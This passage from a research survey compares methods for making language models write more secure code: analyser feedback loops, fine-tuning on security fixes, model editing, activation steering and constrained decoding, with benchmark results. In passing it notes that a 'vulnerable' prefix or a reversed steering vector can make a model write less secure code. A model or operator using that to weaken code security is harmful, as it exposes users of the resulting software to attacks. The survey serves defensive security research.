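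PromSec trains its neural network to produce graphs that have fewer weaknesses but remain similar to the original. The network cannot simply learn from pairs of insecure and corrected programs, because one insecure program has many possible corrections. Graph similarity is only a rough guide to function, since two programs can have nearly the same graph and behave differently.

Both loops start only after the program is complete. Lunghi and colleagues developed two methods that use fewer resources and interrupt the model while it is writing. Their software runs Semgrep after each new line, as long as the unfinished code is valid Python. If Semgrep flags any code, the software deletes it and lets the model continue from an earlier point with the warning in its context.

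In the first method, comment rollback, the model begins each block of code with a comment about what it will do next. After an alarm, the software goes back to the latest comment and adds another, which says that the model will avoid the problem and quotes Semgrep's message. The second method, prompt rollback, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the warning to the end of the user's request, along with advice on fixing that type of problem. GPT-5.2 wrote the advice for each rule in advance. The researchers call this method Steering, but it isn't activation steering because it changes only the prompt.

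If the same alarm returns, prompt rollback deletes everything and the model starts again. This helps when the real mistake comes before the flagged line. In the email example, the alarm might flag the line that runs the query, while the earlier line that builds it unsafely stays in place. Starting again lets the model build the query differently.

### When feedback helps

A loop that runs until an analyser reports no problems will score well with that analyser whether or not the code is secure, so Lunghi and colleagues measured security in other ways. For SecEvalPlus and BaxBench, they used the benchmarks' security tests and exploits. RiskyPy has no such tests, so they asked GPT-5.1 to judge whether each program worked and whether it was secure. To check the security verdicts, two experts each labelled the same 50 programs. They agreed on only 33, and GPT-5.1 matched their verdict on about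 85% of those. GPT-5.1 is therefore a reasonable judge for RiskyPy, but whether a program there is secure is partly a matter of opinion.

The researchers compared the rollback methods with FDSP, PromSec and Self-Refine, a loop in which the model criticises and revises its own code without an analyser. They tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older Qwen2.5 models, with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters. The table shows DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy, where the analysers could help most. The last column compares how much text the model wrote, including text that the software deleted.

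| Method | Works | Works and is secure | Output, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1.0 |
| Comment rollback | 81.3% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Prompt rollback | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8 |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 44.7% | 24.1 |
| Self-Refine (no analyser) | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 |

Prompt rollback raised the share of working and secure programs by about 12 percentage points, or roughly nine of the 73 tasks. FDSP did slightly better but needed almost six times as much output. Across all models and benchmarks, the two rollback methods used 0.9 to 1.9 times as much output as no feedback. Their savings in time are smaller than their savings in output, because running Semgrep after every line is slow compared with a fast model.

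Self-Refine came within one percentage point of prompt rollback and broke fewer programs. Most of the security gain was therefore available without an analyser, which fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that models could often find flaws in their own code when asked to review it. But Self-Refine generated about eleven times as much output, so the analyser's main contribution in this experiment was to reduce the output needed for the improvement.

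Even that may overstate the analyser's contribution. Prompt rollback included GPT-5.2's advice. Comment rollback passed on only Semgrep's message and did not improve the results, so the advice may have mattered more than the warning. The researchers also did not test a simple reminder to write secure code, which adds almost no overhead and, in Wu and colleagues' experiments, nearly doubled the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that were both working and secure.

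PromSec's poor result should be treated with some caution because its creators had not released their trained neural network, so Lunghi and colleagues had to train a replacement. PromSec was also the most expensive method they tested.

On SecEvalPlus, no method produced a statistically significant improvement for any model. Prompt rollback raised DeepSeek's rate from 31.4% to 34.8%, but this could be due to chance. The low recall left little room for improvement. Even if the model had fixed every flagged program, more than 94% of the insecure programs would have remained insecure.

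The Qwen models did not gain significantly on any of the three benchmarks. With prompt rollback on RiskyPy, the share of the larger model's programs that were secure rose from 42.0% to 56.6%, but the share that worked fell from 82.6% to 62.6%. The share that were both secure and working fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

The difference between the models was clearest when a repair required rewriting the surrounding code. Python's `eval` function runs any text as code, which is dangerous if the text comes from a stranger. A programmer who removes it from a calculator has to write other code to interpret formulas. When Semgrep flagged `eval`, prompt rollback led DeepSeek to a working, secure program in 21 of 33 cases and never broke a working one. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 63 cases and broke the program in 23.

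Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one is much easier, because the new parser works nearly the same way. For this warning, DeepSeek succeeded in 30 of 99 cases and broke 2 programs. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 9 and broke 6, and the smaller one had no successes. The two Qwen models behaved similarly despite a fivefold difference in parameters, so size alone doesn't explain these results. DeepSeek is also newer and comes from another company, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

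### When models follow a bad warning

Programmers often ignore false alarms, which at least leaves working code intact, but models are more likely to act on them. The clearest example is the BaxBench setting for outside connections, which the models removed in 79 of 83 cases after Semgrep warned about it. Lunghi and colleagues had told them to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, yet two of the three models never kept the setting.

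The result was a server that nobody outside its container could reach. With prompt rollback, the share of DeepSeek's BaxBench programs that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that were also secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that the exploits broke into also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but much of this drop came from attacks that could no longer reach the server. The fall in successful attacks alone therefore doesn't show that the feedback made the code safer.

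Models ignore some bad warnings. Many RiskyPy tasks require a program that fetches a web address supplied by the user, and Semgrep flags these fetches. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of these cases, so an instruction to put the task first has some use, but a developer cannot rely on it.

A safer approach is to filter the warnings before the model receives them. A company knows which of its servers must accept outside connections, so it can switch off that rule for them. It can also start with the few rules that have a simple fix. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted prompt rollback, and six did so at least ten times for any one model, so the company can feasibly review the relevant rules by hand.

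Lunghi and colleagues also suggest letting the model dispute a warning. It would have to either fix the problem or explain why the task requires the flagged code. They have not tested this. It may work better with stronger models, which are more likely to recognise a false alarm, but a model could also use the explanation to keep a real flaw. Someone would still have to check the disputed cases.

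## Does changing a model's weights make its code safer?

Sending an analyser's warnings back to a model fixes one program at a time, and the model may make the same mistake in the next one. Changing the model's weights could prevent that mistake in everything it writes. In experiments with small models, this has worked well for the types of weakness in the training examples and less reliably for others. Several methods also made the models worse at programming.

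### Learning from security fixes

Most of these methods learn from security fixes in open-source projects. Each fix supplies two nearly identical versions of a function, one vulnerable and one safe. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) gives the example of a Python function that puts a user's text into a web page. The text could contain a script, which would run in other visitors' browsers. The fix passes the text through `markupsafe.escape`, which makes the script harmless. The rest of the function stays the same, so the model needs to learn this call.

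SVEN leaves the model's weights fixed and learns a prefix, a short series of vectors that the model treats as if they came before the user's prompt. The prefix has about 0.1% as many parameters as the model, but it influences everything the model writes. SVEN trains one prefix for secure code and another for vulnerable code. The vulnerable prefix provides a contrast during training, and it also shows how easily somebody could make the model less safe.

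SVEN's training objective adds up three losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. A language-modelling loss, −log *p*, raises *p*, the probability of each changed token under the matching prefix, so the secure prefix learns to produce `markupsafe.escape`. A contrastive loss, −log(*p* / (*p* + *q*)), raises *p* relative to *q*, the token's probability under the other prefix. This loss is not enough alone, because probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 give the same ratio as 0.6 and 0.2, although the token is unlikely in the first case. The third loss penalises the prefix for moving the model's predictions on unchanged code away from the original ones, which helps preserve the model's general ability.

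He and Vechev collected 803 pairs of functions by hand, covering nine types of weakness. They had the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model complete short programs and checked the results with CodeQL. The share of secure programs rose from 59.1% to 92.3% with the secure prefix and fell to 36.8% with the vulnerable one. The share of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. On weaknesses outside the training data, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 53.4% to 77.1% in one set of four types, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% in another set of 13.

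*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which changes a model's weights by adding security examples to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. In one example, the request is for a function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure answer generates a 2,048-bit key, while the insecure answer generates a 1,024-bit one, which is too short.

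SafeCoder uses the standard loss, −log *P*, to make the secure number more likely. For the insecure number, `1024`, it uses an "unlikelihood" loss, −log(1 − *P*). This loss falls from 2.3 to about 0.1 if training lowers the number's probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Both losses apply only to the code that differs between the two answers. Applying them to the whole answer instead lowered the security rate by 11 to 12 percentage points in the two models tested.

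To find more examples, He and colleagues searched 145 million code changes on GitHub for likely security fixes, and kept those that removed all of CodeQL's alarms for a type of weakness. After cleaning, 465 examples remained, which together with SVEN's data covered 25 types of weakness. After training on this data, six models with up to seven billion parameters wrote secure code in 89% to 93% of cases, compared with 59% to 70% after ordinary instruction tuning. Their HumanEval scores were only 0.9 to 2.7 points lower.

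The improvement mostly disappeared on types of weakness outside the training set. Of four models tested, only Mistral-7B clearly improved, from 57.7% to 67.4%, while StarCoder-1B fell from 61.4% to 57.4%. The results on trained weaknesses may also be too favourable because CodeQL both selected the new training data and graded the output. Later audits of SVEN and SafeCoder examined this problem.

### From a fix to an edit

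Model editing aims for similar benefits with a smaller change. Researchers developed most editing methods to correct facts, such as the name of a country's president. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) describes ROME and similar methods as unsuitable for changing broad kinds of harmful behaviour, because they target individual facts. Insecure coding is also a broad behaviour, with no single fact to correct.

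Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, made the first systematic test of editing for this purpose. They took 710 pairs of functions from SVEN's dataset and turned each into an editing example in three steps:

1. Software compares the vulnerable and fixed functions and finds where they first differ.
2. It keeps up to 150 tokens before that point as the context.
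3. It takes the next 50 tokens of the fixed function as the secure continuation.

In the earlier SQL injection example, the context would end after the line that reads `domain` from the web request, and the secure continuation would be the safe `cursor.execute` call. The editing method then makes the model more likely to write this continuation after this context.

### Four ways to change the output

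The researchers tested three editing methods. The simplest is UltraEdit, which Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced and tested on factual edits. It calculates the change to a weight matrix directly instead of through repeated training steps. For each example, it runs the model and records *h*, the vector that enters the matrix. It then computes the gradient, which measures how changes inside the model would affect its error, and uses it to calculate *v*, the shift in the matrix's output that would make the desired answer more likely. It also rescales these signals using running averages from all edits so far, which keeps later edits from overwhelming earlier ones.

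The software stacks the vectors from all examples into two matrices, *H* and *V*, and looks for a weight change Δ that makes ‖*H*Δ − *V*‖² + ‖Δ‖² as small as possible. The first term asks for the desired shifts, and the second keeps the change small. The solution is

Δ = (*H*ᵀ*H* + *I*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*V*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. With only one example, this means that a new input *x* shifts the output by *v* multiplied by (*x* · *h*) / (1 + ‖*h*‖²). If *x* is the same as *h*, and *h* is large, the output shifts by almost exactly *v*. If *x* is perpendicular to *h*, nothing changes. The edit therefore affects other code to the extent that the model represents it in a similar way. This can spread a security fix to related code, but it can also disturb code that has nothing to do with security.

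Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced DINM in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* to stop chatbots from answering harmful requests. It compares the model's activations for a safe and an unsafe response and picks the layer where they differ most. It then trains one weight matrix in that layer to make the safe response more likely, with a penalty for changing the answer to an unrelated question. Sun, Zhang and colleagues instead applied DINM at the fifth-to-last layer of every model, so their results may not reflect what DINM would achieve with its own layer selection.

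DEFER keeps the original weights and stores the edits in an add-on module. In the version that Sun, Zhang and colleagues adapted for code, a router scores each token, and the model uses the edited prediction if the score is above 0.5. The model can therefore apply the edits to a database query but not to the rest of the program.

For comparison, the researchers tested CoSec, which leaves the main model unchanged and runs a second model beside it. The second model, usually a smaller one from the same family, is trained on the same security fixes to distinguish secure tokens from insecure ones. At each step, a rule determines whether to use the second model's predictions to push the main model towards a safer token.

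Running two models makes CoSec slow. Its reported delay is two to three times the original response time, though the measurements range from 1.4 to 3.2 times. UltraEdit added little or no delay, and editing a model took less than two minutes on a single GPU.

### What editing did to six models

Sun, Zhang and colleagues edited six open-weight models with three to eight billion parameters. Each model then completed 24 security-sensitive programs covering the nine types of weakness used in training, and 29 covering 17 unseen types. The models wrote 25 completions for each prompt at three temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is), and the researchers repeated this with ten random seeds. They discarded duplicates and programs that did not compile, and counted the rest as secure if CodeQL raised no relevant alarm. They tested general programming ability with HumanEval's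 164 Python problems. The table averages the results across all six models and the three temperatures.

| Method | Secure, trained weaknesses | Secure, unseen weaknesses | HumanEval, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.6% | 55.0% | 43.3% |
| UltraEdit | 75.0% | 58.5% | 39.3% |
| DINM | 78.1% | 58.5% | 33.7% |
| DEFER | 70.2% | 53.2% | 37.0% |
| CoSec | 71.2% | 57.5% | 37.5% |

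The researchers summarise the gains from editing as 15% to 25%, but these are relative increases, and only some of the models achieved them. In one of the best cases, DINM raised CodeGen-6B's security rate from 65.4% to 84.0%, a gain of 18.6 percentage points, or 28% in relative terms. Across all models, the average relative gain on trained weaknesses was 11.3% for DINM (about 7.5 percentage points) and 6.5% for UltraEdit (about 4.5 percentage points).

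DINM made code more secure than UltraEdit did, but it also did more damage to the model's coding ability. It raised the security rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 62.8% to 74.7%, while the share of HumanEval problems it solved fell from 25.8% to 9.8%. The damage grew with the number of edits. At the lowest temperature, the model solved 23.1% of the problems after 50 edits and 12.8% after all 710. UltraEdit hardly affected this model's HumanEval score, even after all the edits.

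UltraEdit's results also depended on which matrix the researchers edited. By default, they edited one that expands the vector inside a layer. When they instead edited the one that compresses it again, Llama-3.1-8B's HumanEval score at the lowest temperature was 20.5% rather than 38.9%. Many later calculations reuse the compressed vector, so an error there can spread more widely.

The gains transferred unevenly to unseen weaknesses. UltraEdit's average rose by 3.5 points, but all of this came from CodeGen-6B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The other four models barely changed or got slightly worse. CoSec helped more with unseen weaknesses than with those covered in training, which suggests its second model learned some general signs of insecure code.

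Poor transfer would be a serious limitation for stronger models. The training examples mostly concern mistakes that can be fixed locally, such as SQL injection and memory errors. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, frontier models did worst where security depended on an unstated policy, such as which data a response may reveal. Edits that teach a model to check a memory boundary may help little in those cases.

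### When a worse model looks safer

A model may seem more secure only because its programs have stopped working, as with the BaxBench servers that attacks could no longer reach. In the setting with the largest gain on unseen weaknesses, CodeGen-6B with UltraEdit at the highest temperature, the security rate rose from 54.9% to 78.9%, but the HumanEval score fell from 14.0% to 2.5%. The security test did not check whether the programs worked, so we can't tell how much of that gain was real.

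Another limitation is the small number of prompts, which makes the security rates imprecise. For the original Llama-3.1-8B at the lowest temperature, the rate was 68.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 93%. The thousands of completions don't fix this because they all come from the same few prompts. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute rates, since every method was tested on the same prompts. The gains from UltraEdit and DINM mostly survived small changes to the prompt, but all the variations tested came from one SQL injection task.

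CodeQL seems to have been reasonably accurate in this experiment. Sun, Zhang and colleagues inspected 40 programs by hand, half of which CodeQL had flagged, and agreed with its classification of 37. One of the 20 flagged programs was safe, and two of the 20 unflagged programs were vulnerable. If those proportions held for all the output, and CodeQL flagged 30% of programs, it would find about 80% of the vulnerable ones.

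That is much better than the 34% recall that Firouzi and Ghafari measured, probably because each prompt had a known target weakness and the researchers chose CodeQL rules to match it. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it suggests that missing functional tests are a bigger problem for these results than wrong verdicts from CodeQL.

### Repairing an edited model

To restore the lost programming ability, Sun, Zhang and colleagues developed SafeEdit, which takes a model edited with UltraEdit and trains it further on ordinary programming tasks. Such training could undo the security edits, so SafeEdit adds a penalty for moving the edited weights. The objective is

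*L* = *L*(programming) + *μ*‖*θ* − *θ*ₑ‖²,

where *θ* stands for the current values of the edited weights and *θ*ₑ for their values just after editing. The constant *μ* sets the strength of the penalty. All the other weights can change freely.

Across eight models, SafeEdit's first-attempt HumanEval scores were 11.7 to 15.5 percentage points higher than UltraEdit's, depending on the temperature. Its average security rate was 7.4 points higher than UltraEdit's at the lowest temperature, nearly the same at the middle one and 3.5 points lower at the highest.

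These averages include some large losses. At the middle temperature, UltraEdit raised Llama-3.1-8B's security rate from 68.8% to 78.3%, but SafeEdit's extra training brought it back down to 69.7%, despite the penalty.

Most models also ended up better at programming than they were before the editing. StarCoder-3B's score at the middle temperature, for example, rose from 14.2% to 29.1%. The extra training examples consist of programming requests and answers, which probably helped weak models answer HumanEval's questions. But the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the strongest model tested, fell from 82.2% to 74.3%, so SafeEdit could make a strong model worse at programming.

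A fair test of the editing itself would give the original models the same extra training. The closest comparison, with ordinary fine-tuning on two models, had mixed results. Each method's score is the harmonic mean of its security rate and HumanEval score. At the lowest temperature, SafeEdit scored higher than fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B (55.4 to 52.9) but lower on Llama-3.2-3B (43.4 to 45.4).

The most useful results come from a separate benchmark, CodeGuard+, which tests the same programs for both security and functionality. Its 91 prompts cover 34 types of weakness, and it counts a program as secure only if neither CodeQL nor a second analyser, SonarQube, finds a problem. The average secure-and-functional rate was 44.3% for the eight original models, 50.3% after SafeEdit and 36.6% with CoSec. All eight models improved with SafeEdit, so its security gains did not come only from breaking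 programs.

A gain of six points is modest given that SafeEdit took about seven hours for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with a minute and a half for UltraEdit alone. But the developer has to do this only once, and the finished model runs at normal speed, which makes it practical to add CoSec.

### Fine-tuning or better instructions?

A developer can also ask the model for secure code without having access to its weights. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt. The study used ten programming scenarios, each in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and every model wrote ten programs per scenario and language.

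A negative-example prompt shows the model its own insecure code and tells it not to write anything similar. The prompt the researchers call chain-of-thought lists security steps such as validating input. In meta prompting, the model writes its own instructions for secure coding and then follows them. For fine-tuning, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights.

The table shows the average improvement over each model's first attempt for the four models that received every treatment: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The last column sums the severity scores of all weaknesses found, so removing a serious weakness counts for more than removing a minor one.

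| Method | Reduction in programs with a weakness | Reduction in total severity |
|---|---|---|
| Negative example | 12% | 22% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 35% | 43% |
| Meta prompting | 45% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning | 65% | 80% |

For a developer who wants to know how many programs still need fixing, the 65% figure is more useful than the 80% that Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues emphasise. After fine-tuning, about a third of the programs that would have had a weakness still had one.

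The comparison also strongly favours fine-tuning. The researchers trained the models on secure answers to the same ten scenarios they used for testing. The fine-tuned models had in effect seen the answers, while the prompted models had received only general advice or an example of what to avoid. The results show that a model can learn secure solutions to known tasks, but not that it would write safer code for new ones. When He and colleagues tested SafeCoder on new tasks, they found little improvement if the type of weakness was also new.

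The researchers used CodeQL to check both the training answers and the final programs, with some checks by script and by hand. They don't report testing whether the programs worked. A model could therefore have improved its score by leaving out the risky part of a task, as in the editing experiments.

Attempts to make code safer sometimes added new flaws. For example, code written to validate input sometimes used inefficient search patterns that an attacker could use to overload the server. Fine-tuning left some of the original weaknesses in place and also added new types in 5% of cases, compared with about 11% to 14% for the prompts.

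Security instructions are probably a stronger alternative to changing a model's weights now than when researchers began to train models for security. In 2023, He and Vechev found that adding the comment "The following code is secure" had no effect on CodeGen. By contrast, meta prompting halved the number of GPT-5 programs that had a weakness, and a general security reminder also helped GPT-5.6 Sol in tests by Wu and colleagues. Sun, Zhang and colleagues did not compare editing with a security instruction, so their results do not show whether editing would still help a model that already follows one.

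## Does steering a model while it writes make its code safer?

Activation steering, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, nearly eliminated some types of weakness in the code and barely affected others in recent experiments on models with up to 16 billion parameters. In the broader tests, it raised the share of programs that were both secure and usable by about 1 to 10 percentage points.

### How to build a steering vector

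A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in most of these experiments, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token.

To build a steering vector, researchers run the model on matched examples of secure and insecure code and record the activations at one layer. They average each group and subtract:

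*v* = mean(secure) − mean(insecure).

While the model writes new code, software replaces the activations *a* at that layer with

*a* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. The remaining layers continue from the changed numbers, which can lead the model to choose a different token.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token. Two secure examples produce (3, 2) and (5, 2), which average (4, 2). Two insecure examples produce (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average (1, 3). The steering vector is (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1).

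The model now starts writing the email query from the earlier SQL injection example, and its activations are (1, 4). We assume the later layers produce the safe query if the first number is above 3, and valid Python if the second is above 2.5.

| Strength *α* | New activations | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 4) | Works, unsafe |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 3.5) | Works, unsafe |
| 1 | (4, 3) | Works, safe |
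| 2 | (7, 2) | Broken |

The example shows why weak steering may do nothing and strong steering can break the code, although real layers don't have such simple thresholds. The vector's second number reflects a difference between the examples that is unrelated to security, and a larger *α* magnifies that difference too.

Software can also add a vector to the output of individual attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer. Steering a few of them is more precise than steering a whole layer, but researchers first have to find the right ones.

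### What models represent while they write a flaw

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues introduced a steering method called SCS-Code in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). They show a model a secure and an insecure snippet, labelled (A) and (B) in random order, and ask it to choose. They then append each answer in turn and record the activations at the letter. Both prompts contain the same code, and the random order averages out the effect of the letter, so the remaining difference in activations mostly reflects security. Fifty pairs were enough to produce a stable steering vector.

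In Llama-3.1-8B, the secure and insecure answers formed clearly separate groups at layer 15. Wendlinger and colleagues compared this vector with the activations for each token in two password functions. The closest matches were in the secure function, while activations in the other, which used the obsolete hashing method MD5, pointed the opposite way. They conclude that models often represent a flaw internally while writing it.

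Other experiments support this. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, trained simple classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for its own programs. At the best layer, the classifiers separated safe from vulnerable programs with 71% to 87% accuracy, depending on the type of weakness. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, found that using activations to distinguish the two was more accurate than standard prompting. However, a classifier might only detect the name of a dangerous function, which would not show that the model represents the function as dangerous. The paired snippets in SCS-Code are better evidence because both prompts in a pair contain the same function names.

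Researchers disagree about where the signal gets lost. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) argues that it survives until the last layer, where the pressure to produce fluent, correctly formatted text overrides it. *DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the signal in five models. In four, it peaked between 26% and 71% of the way through the layers and was weaker at the end, but in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it did not fade.

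### Why a readable signal may not control the code

A model's activations may contain a signal that researchers can read but the model doesn't use. If activations only reflect a flaw, changing them may not affect what the model writes next.

Yan and Yao tested whether attention heads with a more readable security signal have more influence on Llama-3.1-8B's preference for safe over vulnerable code. They compared the probabilities the model gave to a safe and a vulnerable answer to the same request, then set one head's output to zero and measured how far the preference shifted. They repeated this for the 256 heads (out of 1,024) with the most readable signal. Readability had almost no relation to influence, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02. For each type of weakness, at least 60 heads had a more readable signal than the most influential one. The heads they did not test could have even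 more influence.

The choice of heads made a large difference. Adding security vectors at the most readable heads reduced the average share of vulnerable programs by 8.8 percentage points. Adding them at the most influential heads reduced it by 20.8 points, but also reduced the share of correct programs by 6.1 points.

To avoid this loss, their method, DuoSteer, also adds a vector for correctness. The researchers build this vector by comparing correct and incorrect programs that are all safe, so it should carry little information about security. DuoSteer adds each vector at the heads that most influence the corresponding property. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

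| Weakness | Vulnerable, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% → 0.0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |
| Average | 41.9% → 15.8% | 57.7% → 65.2% |

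CodeQL identified the vulnerable programs, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each program was correct. Each row covers only 51 to 70 tasks, so the rise in missing certificate checks reflects one extra program. The results also favour steering somewhat, because Yan and Yao chose the steering strength and the number of heads using the same tasks on which they report results. When they chose these settings using separate examples, DuoSteer still improved the combined security and correctness score for four of the five weaknesses. On Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, it cut the average share of vulnerable programs from 26.9% to 14.2%.

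The large differences between rows may come from how programmers fix each weakness. Unsafe deserialisation in Python usually involves `pickle`, which can run code hidden in the data it loads, and most fixes replace it with something safer. The differences between safe and vulnerable programs therefore point in similar directions, and their average is a strong vector. Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. For this weakness, 55% of the pairs had no clear type of fix, and an average of unrelated changes steers the model poorly. This explanation is plausible but rests on only five weaknesses.

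Yan and Yao also tested a prompt that lists the pitfalls for each weakness, a comparison missing from the editing experiments. The prompt reduced the average share of vulnerable programs to 16.8%, almost as low as DuoSteer did, but the share of correct programs fell to 40.1%. For this model, the advantage of steering was that more of the code still worked. That advantage could be much smaller for frontier models, since the share of working programs fell by only 1.5 points when Wu and colleagues added a security reminder to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts.

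### Results across more weaknesses

DuoSteer uses separate vectors for each weakness, so an operator has to know which weakness a request involves. SCS-Code is simpler because it uses one general security vector for each model. Wendlinger and colleagues tested it on the CodeGuard+ benchmark, which covers 34 types of weakness, and on CWEval, which covers five programming languages and checks security by running the code. In every test, they used a vector built from Python examples.

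Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, looked for a shared vector within a narrower area, the misuse of cryptographic functions. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages, covering ten kinds of misuse. The two programs in each pair differ in one choice, such as using SHA-256 instead of the broken hash function SHA-1, or a random key instead of a fixed one. They subtracted the activations for the insecure program from those for the secure one to get a repair vector.

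Repair vectors for the same misuse pointed in similar directions across languages. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.61 to 0.69. For different misuses in the same language, it was only 0.10 to 0.13. The vectors also differed greatly in length, so a plain average would mostly reflect the few misuses with the longest vectors. The CrypSteer method therefore scales all repair vectors to the same length, then finds a direction that most of them partly share.

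The table shows the range of changes across models, in percentage points.

| Method and test | Models | How researchers judged security | Secure and usable | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCS-Code on CodeGuard+ | 6 | CodeQL and SonarQube | +0.9 to +7.5 | −2.4 to +4.1 |
| SCS-Code on CWEval | 4 | Running the code | +1.1 to +3.3 | −1.6 to +3.9 |
| CrypSteer | 5 | Rules for each misuse | +2.3 to +9.7 | −3.2 to +1.4 |

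In the SCS-Code rows, "usable" means that a program passed functional tests. For CrypSteer, it means only that the program parsed or compiled and contained the required cryptographic operations, so some of these programs may not work.

The CWEval results are the best evidence of whether steering prevents flaws that an analyser would miss, because CWEval's security tests do not depend on an analyser's rules. The gains were small, and even with steering, only 17% to 20% of programs were both secure and working.

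The smallest gains may not come from the vector's direction. Wendlinger and colleagues also subtracted the vector instead of adding it, which should make code less secure, but the secure-and-functional rates of Llama-3.1-8B and CodeLlama still rose by nearly one percentage point on CodeGuard+.

### Where steering fails or backfires

CrypSteer's vector transferred well within cryptography. When Lu and colleagues rebuilt it without the misuse being tested, the secure-and-usable rate still rose by 1.6 to 8.6 points. One shared vector did slightly better than 40 specialised ones, each for a single misuse in a single language. This may be partly because each specialised vector drew on only 300 original programs, while the shared one drew on 12,000. The experiment doesn't show whether a vector built from cryptographic repairs would help with other flaws, such as path traversal.

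A method's results can also change when other researchers apply it. Sandoval reports that using a separate vector for each type of vulnerability reduced insecure output by up to 74%. When Lu and colleagues adapted this method to cryptography, it raised the secure-and-usable rate by an average of only 1.4 points across five models, compared with 5.6 for CrypSteer. Their test was a partial replication, because it used one shared vector instead of several specialised ones, with the layer and strength they had chosen for CrypSteer. SCS-Code, which they adapted in the same way, raised the rate by 4.0 points on average but slightly lowered it for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

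The choice of layer could matter a great deal. Sandoval's explanation implies that the last layer is the best place to add the vector. But when Wendlinger and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B's choice between two snippets, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect and the last layers had almost none. Choosing between finished snippets is a different task from writing code, so both findings could be right. Sandoval lists three open questions: whether the last-layer explanation holds for other models, whether vectors for several weaknesses interfere with each other when a program needs more than one, and how well steering withstands inputs designed to evade it.

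Too much steering does damage, as in the two-number example. When Lu and colleagues doubled CrypSteer's strength, the secure-and-usable rate fell in four of the five models. Wendlinger and colleagues found that strong steering in either direction made fewer programs work but raised the share that the analysers classified as secure. Some of the editing experiments showed the same pattern.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which examines steering in general, also reports that vectors with a positive average effect often push individual answers the wrong way. One possible remedy is to intervene only when necessary. In *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* (2026), El Husseini, Izza and colleagues identify the internal features linked to vulnerable code and correct the model's activations when it uses them.

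Anyone who can steer a model towards secure code can also steer it towards insecure code by reversing the sign of the steering vector. When CrypSteer's vector was reversed, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's programs that used the secure cryptographic option fell from 62% to 33%. The user of an open-weight model could do this deliberately, and a sign error in a company's software would have the same effect.

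### Controlling the text instead of the activations

Constrained decoding restricts what the model can write without changing its activations. The best-known version for secure code shares the name CodeGuard+ with the benchmark that Fu and colleagues introduced alongside it in 2024. For each task, a developer lists text that the code must or must not contain. For the email query, the developer might forbid `+ domain` and require `(domain,)`, which the safe version uses.

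Before the model chooses each token, software rules out any that would complete a forbidden phrase. The software also keeps several partial programs and favours those closer to including the required text. PackMonitor uses the same principle to limit package names to those on a list. Banning a phrase blocks exactly that phrase and nothing else, so the model could still insert `domain` into the query with a different Python feature.

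Wendlinger and colleagues compared constrained decoding, SCS-Code, and the two combined. The table shows the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

| Model | Benchmark | Neither | SCS-Code | Constrained decoding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | CodeGuard+ | 49.7% | 52.9% | 59.2% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | CodeGuard+ | 52.8% | 60.3% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
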